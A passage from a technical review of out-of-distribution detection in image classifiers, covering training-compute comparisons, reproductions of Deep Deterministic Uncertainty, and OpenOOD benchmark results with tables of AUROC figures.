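$$C \approx 3\,E\,N\,F,$$

where $E$ is the number of epochs, $N$ the number of training images and $F$ the computation in one forward pass. The factor of 3 is there because the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Counting epochs captures only $E$.

A ResNet50 needs a little over twice as much computation per image as a ResNet18, so its 100 epochs take about as much computation as 230 ResNet18 epochs. By the same estimate, training a Wide-ResNet-28-10 for 350 epochs, as in the DDU comparison, takes more computation than 3,000 ResNet18 epochs. An ImageNet epoch has about 26 times as many images as a CIFAR-10 epoch, and the images are larger.

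Even with the same network and data, the amount of learning in an epoch can differ, because batch size determines the number of weight updates. Haas and colleagues used batches of 1,024 images where memory allowed, which gives 49 updates per epoch on CIFAR-10, but trained LogitNorm+ with batches of 128, which gives 391. Sixty epochs with the large batches therefore provide about as many updates as eight with the small ones, but require several times the computation.

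Each training length also needs its own learning-rate schedule. The 60-epoch runs cut the learning rate at epochs 40 and 50, and the 350-epoch runs cut it at epochs 150 and 250. A 350-epoch run still has its initial learning rate at epoch 60, so stopping it there would make it an unfairly weak control.

A 350-epoch schedule may also be longer than necessary. Regmi and colleagues trained ordinary ResNet18s for only 100 epochs and reached 94.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the 93.7% that Haas and colleagues reached after 350. The recipes differ in other ways, but much of the apparent saving in training might be possible without normalisation.

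Training cost also includes tuning runs that are left out of the results table. T2FNorm divides the scaled features by a temperature, which Regmi and colleagues set to 0.1 after testing a range of values. Trying five temperatures at 100 epochs each would take 500 epochs before the final run. One value worked for all their networks and datasets, so later users may be able to skip the search. Feature length has no temperature, but the number of epochs is also a setting, and 60, 100 and 150 were used for different networks and datasets. Any runs with other epoch counts also belong in the total.

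### An ensemble on the same budget

Five ResNet18s trained for 60 epochs each take 300 epochs in total, less than one ResNet18 trained for 350. Comparing an ensemble of five short runs with a single long run is therefore fair, at least in training compute. The follow-up paper doesn't include such an ensemble, although Haas and colleagues had already trained fifteen short normalised networks and could have averaged five of them without further training.

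Such an ensemble might also recover the accuracy that short training loses. In the DDU comparison, five-network ensembles were 0.6 to 1.0 points more accurate than single networks of the two types discussed earlier, a gain about as large as the loss here. This would need testing, because networks trained for only 60 epochs might gain more or less.

Training the ensemble takes 50 fewer epochs, which saves the equivalent of 7.5 million forward passes by the formula above, but the ensemble needs four extra passes for every new image. These extra passes cancel the saving after about 1.9 million images. A system that classifies a few thousand images a day would take more than a year to reach that number, while a busy web service might reach it within hours.

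Training compute matters more when the network has to be retrained often. In Mukhoti and colleagues' active learning experiment, the training set takes 56 rounds to reach 300 digit images. Over those rounds, a three-network ensemble requires training 168 networks, compared with 56 for DDU.

### Fitting, memory and time per image

After training, DDU must also fit its Gaussians. This takes one forward pass through the training set, which is about a third of the computation of an epoch, plus the computation of the covariance matrices. On CIFAR-10, this adds little to the 350 epochs of training.

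Memory can matter a great deal. Fortuna, an open-source software library with an implementation of DDU, computes a mean and a covariance matrix for every class, as the method requires. For $K$ classes and $d$ features, the matrices hold $Kd^2$ numbers. An ImageNet classifier based on a ResNet-50 has 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, so

$$1{,}000 \times 2{,}048^2 \approx 4.2 \text{ billion}.$$

The table compares this with other detectors for the same network, at four bytes per number.

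| What the detector stores | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| One covariance matrix per class | 4.2 billion | 17 GB |
| One shared covariance matrix | 4.2 million | 17 MB |
| All training vectors, for nearest neighbour | 2.6 billion | 10.5 GB |
| Five complete ResNet-50s | 0.13 billion | 0.5 GB |

Because the matrices are symmetric, storing only half of each would reduce the first row to about 8 GB. DDU would still need far more memory than the ensemble it is supposed to replace with fewer resources. Memory isn't a problem on CIFAR-10 with 640 features, where the ten matrices take only 16 MB. Sharing one matrix would solve the problem on ImageNet too, but using separate matrices raised AUROC on ImageNet-O by almost ten points.

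Although DDU needs only one forward pass, its density calculation can also slow down each prediction. Multiplying a feature vector by 1,000 such matrices takes about 4 billion multiplications, roughly as many as the ResNet-50's forward pass. On CIFAR-10, the same step adds less than 0.1% to the computation of a Wide-ResNet-28-10.

Mukhoti and colleagues measured DDU's running time on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. They used photographs from Pascal VOC 2012, a dataset with 21 classes including the background.

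| Method | Time per forward pass |
|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 275 ms |
| DDU | 264 ms |
| Deep ensemble, three networks | 876 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, five passes | 1,577 ms |

DDU is 3.3 times as fast as the ensemble, and the networks segment the images about equally well. DDU is also slightly faster than the plain network, which is odd because it does the same work and also computes densities. That 12 ms difference presumably comes from the code or the measurement, but the ensemble is too much slower to explain that way. The test used only 21 classes, too few to show the memory and speed problems that DDU would have with 1,000.

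Other detectors save storage or training time but need more computation per prediction. The detector in *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) doesn't store training features, but it runs three versions of each image through the network and computes gradients near the end of the network. The graph-based detector in *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) trains only 578,860 weights, compared with 11.6 million for most of its rivals. It trains faster but takes slightly longer per prediction because it must search for neighbours and build a graph. If its image features come from a network that someone else has trained, a full account would include that training too.

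### Compute figures in recent papers

Some papers from 2025 and 2026 report computational requirements alongside detection results. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that replacing an ordinary linear layer with a new classification layer adds 0.67% to the training time per epoch and 0.50% to the prediction time per image, and lowers the FPR95 from 66.2% to 52.1%. For detection in network data, *What Information Matters?* (2026) lists training time, prediction time, peak memory and FPR95 in one table. Its method has a lower error than its rivals and takes about as long to run, but two to three times as long to train.

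Training time in hours is less useful without the number of processors. According to *GOOD* (2025), NCIS, a method that generates artificial OOD images for training, needs up to 13 hours on eight A100 processors just to prepare its feature vectors. That is up to 104 processor-hours, so listing only "13 hours" in a table would understate the computation by a factor of eight.

Papers also define "inference time" differently. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) measures it from loading the model to the final output, one image at a time. Park and colleagues time the computation of the detection score in batches of 256 and report setup separately. Loading a model can take longer than classifying an image, so the first measurement is a poor guide to the speed of a system that loads its model once and runs for weeks.

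The measured difference between two detectors also depends on what the timer includes. If the forward pass takes 10 ms and the detectors take 0.1 ms and 1 ms to compute their scores, the scoring times differ tenfold but the total times differ by only 9%. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that its method's running time is close to that of Mahalanobis distance because extracting the features takes most of the time for both.

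Park and colleagues also point out that their rivals' setup times leave out tuning on OOD validation images. Their own detector has one setting, which they can choose by hand or automatically from ID images alone. Its average AUROC on the four OpenOOD training sets is 87.20% with the manual choice and 86.24% with the automatic one, against 86.23% for nearest-neighbour distance. The automatic version therefore has almost no lead over a tuned rival, though it takes much less time to set up.

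### Equal budgets, cost curves and target scores

The simplest fair test gives every method the same amount of training. Regmi and colleagues trained ordinary, LogitNorm and T2FNorm networks for 100 epochs each, on three architectures with five runs per setting. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and maximum softmax as the score, the average AUROCs were 90.9%, 95.8% and 96.2% respectively. These results are much better evidence for normalising features during training than a table of copied figures. They also depend heavily on the score. With energy, LogitNorm fell to 86.7%, below the ordinary networks' 92.0%.

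A single budget can still favour methods that learn quickly. If one method leads after 60 epochs and another after 350, a comparison at only one of those budgets would be misleading. Plotting each method's detection performance against training compute would show where the lead changes. Park and colleagues plot AUROC against computation time for detectors applied to trained networks, but they standardise both axes, so readers can see the ranking but not how many seconds an extra point of AUROC takes. For training methods, such a curve requires a lot of compute because each training length needs a separate run. Points at 60, 100 and 350 epochs would take 510 epochs per method and seed.

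Another comparison is how much training each method needs to reach a fixed target score. This suits someone with a known requirement, but the result depends on the target. Among the four ResNet18 combinations above, the network with normalisation reaches an AUROC of 95% on SVHN in 60 epochs, while the ordinary network doesn't reach it after 350. If the requirement is 93.5% accuracy, only the ordinary network trained for 350 epochs meets it. Checking whether a run has reached an AUROC target also requires OOD images.

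The target also has to allow for differences between seeds. The fifteen normalised ResNet18s trained for 60 epochs scored between 96.3% and 98.6% on SVHN. All of them passed 96%, so reaching that target would take one run of 60 epochs. Reaching 98% would sometimes take several runs. If a quarter of runs succeeded, it would take four on average, or 240 epochs.

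## Later tests of Deep Deterministic Uncertainty and similar methods

The DDU results above come from Mukhoti and colleagues, who invented the method, and from Haas and colleagues, who worked from the same code. Two other groups wrote their own implementations and got much worse results. They also used the scores for harder tasks than distinguishing datasets, such as predicting when the classifier will make a mistake.

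### Ranking mistakes on corrupted images

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods that need only one network and one forward pass. DUQ, SNGP and DDU are designed to preserve distances between inputs. MIR, DCU and PostNet are designed to keep more information about the image in the features. MIR trains the network to reconstruct its input, DCU uses contrastive pretraining, and PostNet fits a flexible density model to each class during training. Like DDU, these three score an image by the density of its features.

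Postels and colleagues trained the networks on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, with five training runs per method. The main test used the ordinary test images plus copies with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. They call an uncertainty score calibrated if it ranks wrong predictions above right ones. They measure this with AUROC rather than ECE because most of the scores aren't probabilities. They compute the AUROC across all severities of each corruption, then average over the 15 kinds.

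They also introduce a second measure. Sort the $N$ predictions from most to least certain, and let $A_i$ be the accuracy on the first $i$. Then

$$\text{AULC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{A_i}{A_N} - 1,$$

and dividing by the value for a perfect ordering gives the relative version, rAULC. Random ordering scores about 0 and perfect ordering scores 1. If the order is right, wrong, right, wrong, the AULC is 0.33. The best possible order gives 0.58, so the rAULC is 0.57.

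The table gives AUROCs in percent. The detection columns are for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Detecting SVHN | Detecting CIFAR-100 | Ranking mistakes, corrupted CIFAR-10 | Ranking mistakes, corrupted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | – | – | 78.2 | 76.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 88.5 | 82.0 | 86.6 | 81.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 93.7 | 75.8 | 85.0 | 82.4 |
| SNGP | 92.5 | 86.1 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
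| DUQ | 84.3 | 76.6 | 77.3 | – |
| MIR | 91.6 | 84.0 | 79.0 | 72.6 |
| DCU | 99.2 | 92.1 | 79.4 | 75.0 |
| PostNet | – | – | 78.4 | 74.3 |
| DDU | 66.3 | 63.8 | 67.3 | 63.5 |

Postels and colleagues conclude that single-pass methods detect OOD images well but are poorly calibrated under gradual shift. The clearest example is DCU, which detects images of house numbers almost perfectly but ranks mistakes about as well as plain softmax entropy. Of the six methods, only SNGP beats softmax entropy on both corrupted datasets. It is also the only one that takes its uncertainty from the class predictions.

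DDU fits only half of that conclusion, because in this study it was bad at both jobs.

### How a good detector can miss mistakes

Suppose a network misclassifies 10 of 100 clean images and 40 of 100 blurred ones. A score of 0 for every clean image and 1 for every blurred one separates the two groups perfectly. But its AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones is only 0.70, because it gives the 40 wrong predictions on blurred images the same score as the 60 correct ones.

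The result is worse if the score reacts to harmless changes. Suppose we add 100 images with a slight colour shift, the network again gets only 10 wrong, and all 100 receive a score of 2. The score still separates clean images from altered ones perfectly, but its AUROC for ranking mistakes falls to exactly 0.50.

Feature density can have this problem because it measures how unusual an image's features are, and an unusual picture of a truck can still be easy to recognise as a truck. Softmax entropy at least depends on how close the decision between classes was. Postels and colleagues give a similar explanation, that features contain information unrelated to whether the prediction is correct.

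They also suggest that single-pass methods do badly because these methods treat the network's weights as certain. This can't be the main reason, since plain softmax entropy also uses one fixed set of weights and ranks mistakes better than DDU.

The test is also somewhat unfair to DDU as Mukhoti and colleagues described it, because it ranks every prediction by density alone, without the softmax entropy. But they don't say how to combine the two numbers into one ranking, so anyone who wants a single warning score has to devise their own method.

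### Why this version of DDU did so badly

An AUROC of 66.3% on SVHN is about 28 points below the figure Mukhoti and colleagues reported for a ResNet-50. Haas and colleagues reran the experiment with the same architecture and averaged 95.5%, so the original figure is reproducible and the gap must come from something in the new version.

Postels and colleagues reimplemented all the methods in another software framework. They list public code they relied on for DUQ and SNGP, but none for DDU. Their DDU networks classified 88.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, well below the 93.7% that Haas and colleagues got from an ordinary ResNet18. Their recipe differs in its image augmentation and 100-dimensional feature space, among other things. The main text gives the architecture as ResNet-50, but the appendix gives it as ResNet-18. The SVHN result also had a standard deviation of 7.3 points over the five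 runs, which suggests unstable features.

These figures are therefore weak evidence about DDU as published, but they show that the method is easy to get wrong, which matters because it is promoted as simple. The wider point about density scores is better supported, because MIR and DCU detected out-of-distribution inputs well but were, on the whole, no better than softmax entropy at ranking mistakes.

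The street-scene tests gave similar results. The networks in these tests assign a class to every pixel, and AUROC measures how well the uncertainty score ranks misclassified pixels above correct ones. On corrupted photographs from the Cityscapes dataset, DDU had an AUROC of 73.1%, compared with 81.5% for softmax and 83.5% for an ensemble. In a second test, networks were trained on midday scenes from a driving simulator and tested as the sun set or the rain increased. DDU fell to 46.7%, slightly worse than guessing, while softmax reached 85.4% and MIR, the other density method tested, reached 74.4%. Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently beat softmax, but on the simulator it scored 85.3%, about the same as softmax.

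### Is the feature-space constraint needed?

DDU's own ablations gave the feature-space constraint only modest support, since spectral normalisation helped the density score a lot on just one dataset pair, CIFAR-100 against Tiny ImageNet. Normalisation also slows training. Postels and colleagues measured 2.26 milliseconds per image for DDU and 1.14 for a plain network.

They also varied the strength of each method's constraint, training on handwritten digits and testing on rotated ones. Only MIR got clearly better at ranking mistakes as its constraint got stronger, and for DDU the correlation was weak. The network was a plain stack of three hidden layers without residual connections, so the result is weak evidence about the two-sided constraint that DDU is supposed to use.

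The DUQ results have a related problem. Postels and colleagues chose each method's settings by validation loss, which selected a gradient penalty of zero for DUQ, so they tested it without its constraint. Ordinary validation loss is computed on ID images, so keeping information that only helps with unfamiliar images does not lower it.

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, tested the constraint more directly, although not on DDU. They used NatPN, which fits a density model to the features, and DUE, a relative of SNGP with a Gaussian process as its output layer. They trained ResNet18s on digits and CIFAR images with no constraint, with residual connections only, or with residual connections and a limit on stretching. They averaged each result over five seeds. They also ran the comparison on Camelyon, a set of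 tissue images from different hospitals.

The full constraint reduced feature collapse in toy examples, mainly because of the residual connections. Mukhoti and colleagues had guessed that these connections might matter more than spectral normalisation. The full constraint could improve OOD detection on digits and CIFAR-10, but it made no significant improvement on CIFAR-100 or Camelyon.

Charpentier and colleagues also found that networks with the full constraint were worse at OOD generalisation, by which they mean classifying altered images of the old classes correctly. (Harun and colleagues used the same phrase for learning new classes.) The training digits, for example, are all white, so colour is irrelevant to the label, and a network that ignores colour will classify a coloured 7 correctly. A network that has to preserve colour maps the coloured 7 to a region of feature space with no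 training digits, which makes the change easier to detect but the digit harder to classify.

The design partly creates this trade-off, because the detector should flag coloured digits and the classifier should also label them correctly. A system could in principle do both, but it seems odd to want the detector to flag every image that the classifier handles well. One can't tell from the training labels whether colour matters to the user.

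The CIFAR-100 finding may be consistent with DDU's ablations. Charpentier and colleagues average over five OOD datasets, including house numbers, faces, tissue images and house numbers with their pixel values multiplied by 255. Most of these look nothing like the training images. DDU's five-point gain was on Tiny ImageNet, a near-OOD dataset. Of the five datasets in the average, only STL-10, a set of everyday objects, might be comparable. Normalisation also didn't improve DDU's density score when the model was trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against house numbers.

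Other choices mattered far more. The table shows how the AUROC (%) changed for networks classifying CIFAR-100.

| Change | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| More flexible density model | NatPN | 51.0 | 72.9 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 | NatPN | 76.9 | 89.1 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 | DUE | 81.7 | 90.2 |
| ResNet50 instead of ResNet18 | NatPN | 81.8 | 89.1 |
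| ResNet50 instead of ResNet18 | DUE | 88.0 | 90.2 |

The first row resembles DDU's results, where giving each class its own covariance matrix mattered more on near-OOD images than normalising the weights did. Charpentier and colleagues also found that training the features and the uncertainty model together generally worked better than fitting the uncertainty model to frozen features, as DDU does. This advantage might not apply to DDU, though, because its Gaussians need no training of their own.

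Overall, residual connections have decent support, but adding spectral normalisation helps only on some dataset pairs and can cost accuracy on altered images.

### DDU on ImageNet

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested DDU itself in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They reimplemented 19 methods and ran each with five seeds on CIFAR-10 and, except for DUQ, on ImageNet. For ImageNet, they started with ResNet-50s pretrained on that dataset and trained them for 50 more epochs with each method.

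DDU came last at OOD detection on ImageNet, with an AUROC of 67.5%. The OOD images were ImageNet photographs with mild corruptions (level two of five), so they still showed classes the classifier was trained on. The test therefore measures sensitivity to image quality more than recognition of unfamiliar objects. However, corruptions at this level cut accuracy by 27%, so a useful detector should respond to them.

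Mahalanobis distance ranked first, but it had the advantage of being the only method to train its detector on examples of OOD images, which had the same corruptions at the same level. The ensembles overtook it at corruption level three, and it fell below the plain network at levels four and five.

Several choices may have hurt DDU. ImageNet has about 1,200 training images per class and a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so each class's covariance matrix needs adjusting, as on CIFAR-100. Mucsányi and colleagues also applied spectral normalisation only after the networks had done most of their learning. They chose the learning rate and weight decay by how well each method predicted its own mistakes. They measured this for DDU with a score based on the softmax outputs, so they apparently tuned DDU without considering the density score used in the OOD test.

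DDU was also slow in their timings, with an average forward time of 2.39 seconds per batch on ImageNet, against 0.06 for the plain network and 0.48 for a deep ensemble. The accompanying text describes the timings inconsistently, so the exact ratio is doubtful. But DDU can be expected to run slowly with 1,000 classes, because its density calculation takes a lot of computation.

### Different tasks and different datasets

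No method was best at every task. EDL and PostNet, which train one network to output a distribution over class probabilities, were the best at detecting their own misclassifications on ImageNet. They lost that advantage when methods were scored on accuracy after rejecting the most uncertain images, because their classifiers were less accurate overall. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, was no better than the unmodified network at separating mistakes from correct predictions, but its ECE was much lower. Mahalanobis distance was the best OOD detector but was useless for detecting mistakes on in-distribution images.

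Rankings also changed between datasets. For OOD detection, the rank correlation between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results was only 0.37, and on nine of the 13 metrics it was below 0.5. Some of this is probably noise, since methods with nearly equal scores can easily change order. Even so, DDU's strong CIFAR results are weak evidence of where it would rank on ImageNet.

The finding about corrupted images needs the same caution. On CIFAR-10, Mucsányi and colleagues saw the ranking of mistakes get worse as corruption increased, as Postels and colleagues had. On ImageNet, the ranking stayed almost constant for every method except Mahalanobis, even as accuracy fell below 25%. ImageNet's larger and more varied training data may explain the difference. The ImageNet result doesn't show that feature density is robust to corruption, because the test again used a softmax-based score for DDU.

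### Are the two kinds of uncertainty separate?

DDU uses separate scores for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, whereas ensembles and similar methods split one predictive entropy into two parts. Mucsányi and colleagues tested whether those parts measure different things and found that they ranked images similarly. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 for all 12 methods tested. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12.

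Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet and the network has learned less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

This test covered only methods that produce a distribution over predictions, so it left out DDU's pair of scores. The closest evidence comes from a pair the researchers assembled themselves, Mahalanobis distance and the entropy of a plain network, which had a correlation of just 0.15. DDU also combines a distance-like score with softmax entropy, so its two scores could well be weakly correlated too. But low correlation isn't enough, since a random number would also be uncorrelated with any other score. Each score also has to track its own kind of uncertainty, and DDU's density did that poorly on corrupted ImageNet photographs.

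### Results from 2026

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library for uncertainty methods and a new benchmark. It repeats the original claim that DDU is comparable to deep ensembles at OOD detection, but the main text doesn't mention DDU when discussing the benchmark. The results are still useful as a standard for DDU to meet. The benchmark used ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, with three runs per method. Deep ensembles and CreRL, which predicts a set of plausible probability distributions instead of one, both clearly beat the single network on far-OOD images. EDL and PostNet were among the worst methods.

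The benchmark is also relevant to DDU's case for active learning. Density had its clearest advantage over softmax entropy on a pool of mostly ambiguous digits. In the more ordinary pools that Hofman and colleagues used, total uncertainty worked at least as well as epistemic uncertainty. On two tabular datasets, no method beat labelling the examples where a plain network's top two classes were closest. DUQ, which uses a single network, did nearly as well as the ensembles on CIFAR-10. Separating out epistemic uncertainty seems to help when the pool is full of ambiguous examples, but there is little sign that it helps otherwise.

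### What still needs a rerun

Other researchers have reproduced DDU's average result on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, at least with its original code and a long training run. There has been no comparable check of its lead over ensembles on CIFAR-100. None of these studies repeats the original Wide-ResNet comparison with its 25 runs, and the poor ImageNet result was measured on corrupted photographs, so it can't confirm or refute the ImageNet-O figures.

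The most useful missing experiment would be to train networks with and without residual connections, and with and without spectral normalisation, keeping everything else as similar as possible. Five seeds for each of the four combinations would take only 20 training runs. Each network could then be scored by both density and softmax entropy on near-OOD, far-OOD and corrupted images with almost no extra computation. The same networks could be used to measure how strongly DDU's two scores correlate, and to test whether rejecting images by density first and ranking the rest by entropy catches more mistakes than entropy alone.

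## OpenOOD and the choice of out-of-distribution test images

Some of the disagreement about DDU comes from the choice of OOD images. Mukhoti and colleagues tested their ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-O, while Mucsányi and colleagues used corrupted photographs of classes that the classifier was trained on. OpenOOD is a shared benchmark meant to prevent such mismatches by giving every method the same networks, datasets and code. It has made results much easier to compare, but any fault in the shared test images affects every study that uses them, and several popular collections of OOD images contain many pictures of classes that the classifiers were trained on.

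### Why researchers built OpenOOD

*OpenOOD*, the paper on the first edition, reports that some researchers published results only for the datasets where their method did well. Some benchmarks had scores above 99%, which left little to improve, and papers that used the same datasets prepared the images differently. Researchers in neighbouring fields were working on nearly the same problem with separate tests. In open-set recognition, for example, researchers usually hold out some classes of a single dataset, as in Cottier's second task. The first edition put 35 methods from these fields into one codebase with nine benchmarks, four of them for OOD detection.

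Zhang and colleagues fixed several faults of the first version of OpenOOD in version 1.5. In the first version, the extra images for outlier exposure shared classes with the OOD test images, so methods that used them were trained on labelled examples of the classes they were later tested on detecting. Version 1.5 uses separate classes for the training, validation and test OOD images. It also uses three training runs instead of one on the smaller datasets, adds the ImageNet-200 benchmark and tests nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K.

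The extra runs matter for unstable methods. OpenGAN, which trains a generative network on the classifier's features, has an average AUROC of 54.6% on the far-OOD datasets for CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 15.5 points over three runs. A single run could have made OpenGAN look useful or much worse than guessing.

### The four benchmarks

| Training set | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | OOD validation images | Main network |
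|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 other classes of Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18, three runs |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 other classes of Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18, three runs |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 images from OpenImage-O | ResNet-18, three runs |
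| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 images from OpenImage-O | One pretrained ResNet-50 |

Zhang and colleagues report AUROC, average precision and FPR95, but their main tables give only AUROC, averaged over the datasets in each group. For ImageNet-1K they also test two transformers. Before using Tiny ImageNet and Places365 with the CIFAR classifiers, they removed about 2,500 images that overlapped with the known classes.

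Separate validation images only partly address the tuning problem that Shafaei and colleagues exposed. The validation and test classes differ, but the CIFAR benchmarks take their validation images from Tiny ImageNet, which is also a near-OOD test set. The two sets probably share a photographic style and any traces of resizing, so a detector with adjustable settings may do better on Tiny ImageNet than on a dataset from an unfamiliar source. For ImageNet, OpenImage-O likewise supplies both validation and test images.

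The near and far groups also changed between editions. The first edition put iNaturalist and OpenImage-O in the near group for ImageNet, and version 1.5 puts them in the far group. A near-OOD average from the first edition therefore can't be compared with one from version 1.5.

### Near and far results

The table gives the average AUROC in percent for some of the best-known methods. ReAct caps unusually large feature values, and ASH removes most of the values in a late layer and simplifies the rest. LogitNorm is a training method, and the other four are scores computed from an ordinary trained network.

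| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.64 | 92.96 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| ReAct | 87.11 | 90.42 | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 78.17 | 95.74 |
| LogitNorm | 92.33 | 96.74 | 74.62 | 91.54 |

No method is best on every dataset, and someone who read only the CIFAR results would pick the wrong detector for a large classifier. ASH is the best of these methods on ImageNet-1K but the worst on CIFAR-10, where it is 13 points below maximum softmax on near-OOD images. Nearest-neighbour distance beats maximum softmax on CIFAR-10 but is five points below it on the near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K.

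On ImageNet-1K, AUROC is 9 points higher on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones for maximum softmax, and almost 18 points higher for ASH. This gap is partly built in, because OpenOOD defined the ImageNet groups by their difficulty for existing detectors. The CIFAR groups are better evidence because they depend on content. On CIFAR-10, the far images are easier for all five methods, but by less than five points. On CIFAR-100, they are harder for maximum softmax, with an AUROC of 77.8% on far-OOD images and 80.3% on near-OOD ones. Digits and textures may look nothing like the training images to a person, but the classifier's confidence on them is not necessarily low.

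Training on sample OOD images helps most when they resemble the test images. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, outlier exposure reaches 88.3% on near-OOD images, eight points above maximum softmax, but only 81.4% on far-OOD images, where several methods that use no extra images score higher. The OOD images it trains on come from ImageNet classes, as do the images in Tiny ImageNet, which makes up half of the near-OOD group.

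Zhang and colleagues also stress that data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of its images, can improve detection. An augmentation called AugMix raises the near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 76.0% to 77.5% for maximum softmax and from 78.2% to 82.2% for ASH, the highest in the paper. All six augmentations tested on ImageNet-1K improve ASH on near-OOD images, though some only slightly.

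The benefit of augmentation seems less general than they suggest. On ImageNet-200, five of the same six augmentations make ASH worse on near-OOD images, and RegMixup, which trains on blends of two images, lowers ASH's score by three points. Even on ImageNet-1K, only AugMix improves ASH on far-OOD images. AugMix is therefore a reasonable choice, but the evidence for augmentation in general is mixed.

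### Training objectives on the same benchmark

A standard benchmark also lets other researchers test one design choice without rebuilding everything else. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) used it to compare cross-entropy with three alternatives. Prototype loss pulls each image's features towards a learned centre for its class. Triplet loss moves an image's features closer to those of an image in the same class than to those of an image in another class. Average precision (AP) loss trains the network to rank images of a class above all other images.

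They trained five ResNet-18s for each combination. The table gives the average AUROC in percent.

| Objective | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.23 | 90.98 | 80.94 | 80.46 | 83.54 | 91.16 |
| Prototype | 87.87 | 91.28 | 79.95 | 79.85 | 80.78 | 89.73 |
| Triplet | 88.85 | 92.25 | 76.95 | 80.50 | 74.44 | 84.70 |
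| AP | 88.80 | 92.34 | 79.32 | 77.68 | 82.47 | 90.54 |

Cross-entropy is the best in both columns on ImageNet-200, although it looks like one of the weaker choices on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-200, triplet loss is nine points behind cross-entropy on near-OOD images and classifies only 68% of images correctly, compared with 87% for cross-entropy.

Genç and colleagues point out that the objectives don't all use the same detection score. Triplet networks use the distance to the nearest training image, and the others use softmax confidence or entropy. This difference could explain triplet loss's small lead on CIFAR-10, where nearest-neighbour distance also beat softmax confidence by 2.6 points on Zhang and colleagues' ordinary networks. But it can't explain most of triplet loss's nine-point deficit on ImageNet-200, where switching from softmax confidence to nearest-neighbour distance lowered the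 ordinary networks' results by less than two points.

The cross-entropy results are also a useful check on the benchmark, because they agree with the maximum softmax results from Zhang and colleagues more closely than is usual between two groups in this field. The results differ by at most 0.3 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-200, they differ by 0.2 points for near-OOD images and one point for far-OOD images.

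### Altered images of known classes

A semantic shift is a new kind of object, and a covariate shift is a change in how a known object looks, such as a blurred photo or a drawing of a dog. Standard OOD tests include only semantic shifts. Full-spectrum tests add covariate shifts, so the detector must accept altered images of known classes while still flagging new ones.

For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues add three datasets to the in-distribution (ID) test images. ImageNet-C has 10,000 images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels. ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons and other renditions of 200 of the classes, and ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. The table gives the AUROC in percent for three scores, including GradNorm, which uses the size of a gradient in the last layer, and SHE, which compares the features with a stored pattern for each class.

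| Score | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 76.02 | 60.79 | 85.23 | 72.32 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 | 62.70 | 90.25 | 83.49 |
| SHE | 73.78 | 61.21 | 90.92 | 83.04 |

The combined figures understate the problem because almost half of the ID images are still ordinary test images. The AUROC for a mixed ID set is a weighted average:

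$$A_{\text{full}} = w\,A_{\text{ordinary}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{altered}}.$$

There are 45,000 ordinary ID images and 50,000 additional ones, of which 30,000 are from ImageNet-R, 10,000 are from ImageNet-V2 and 10,000 are corrupted images. This makes $w$ 45,000/95,000, or about 0.47. Solving for the last term gives an AUROC of 47% for maximum softmax, 50% for SHE and 53% for GradNorm. On near-OOD images, these detectors are therefore close to chance at distinguishing a new class from an altered picture of an old one.

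AugMix with SHE has the best full-spectrum result on near-OOD images, at 69.7%. MOS, which sorts the classes into groups before classifying, drops the least, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

Zhang and colleagues, like Ahmed and Courville, think that a system should tolerate such changes. They add that users may discard a correct classification if the detector flags the image. That objection is fair when the classification is correct, but by the same calculation the classifier gets only about 35% of the additional images right, given its accuracy of 76.18% on the ordinary images and 54.35% on the combined set. A warning seems useful when the classifier will probably be wrong, whatever made the image difficult.

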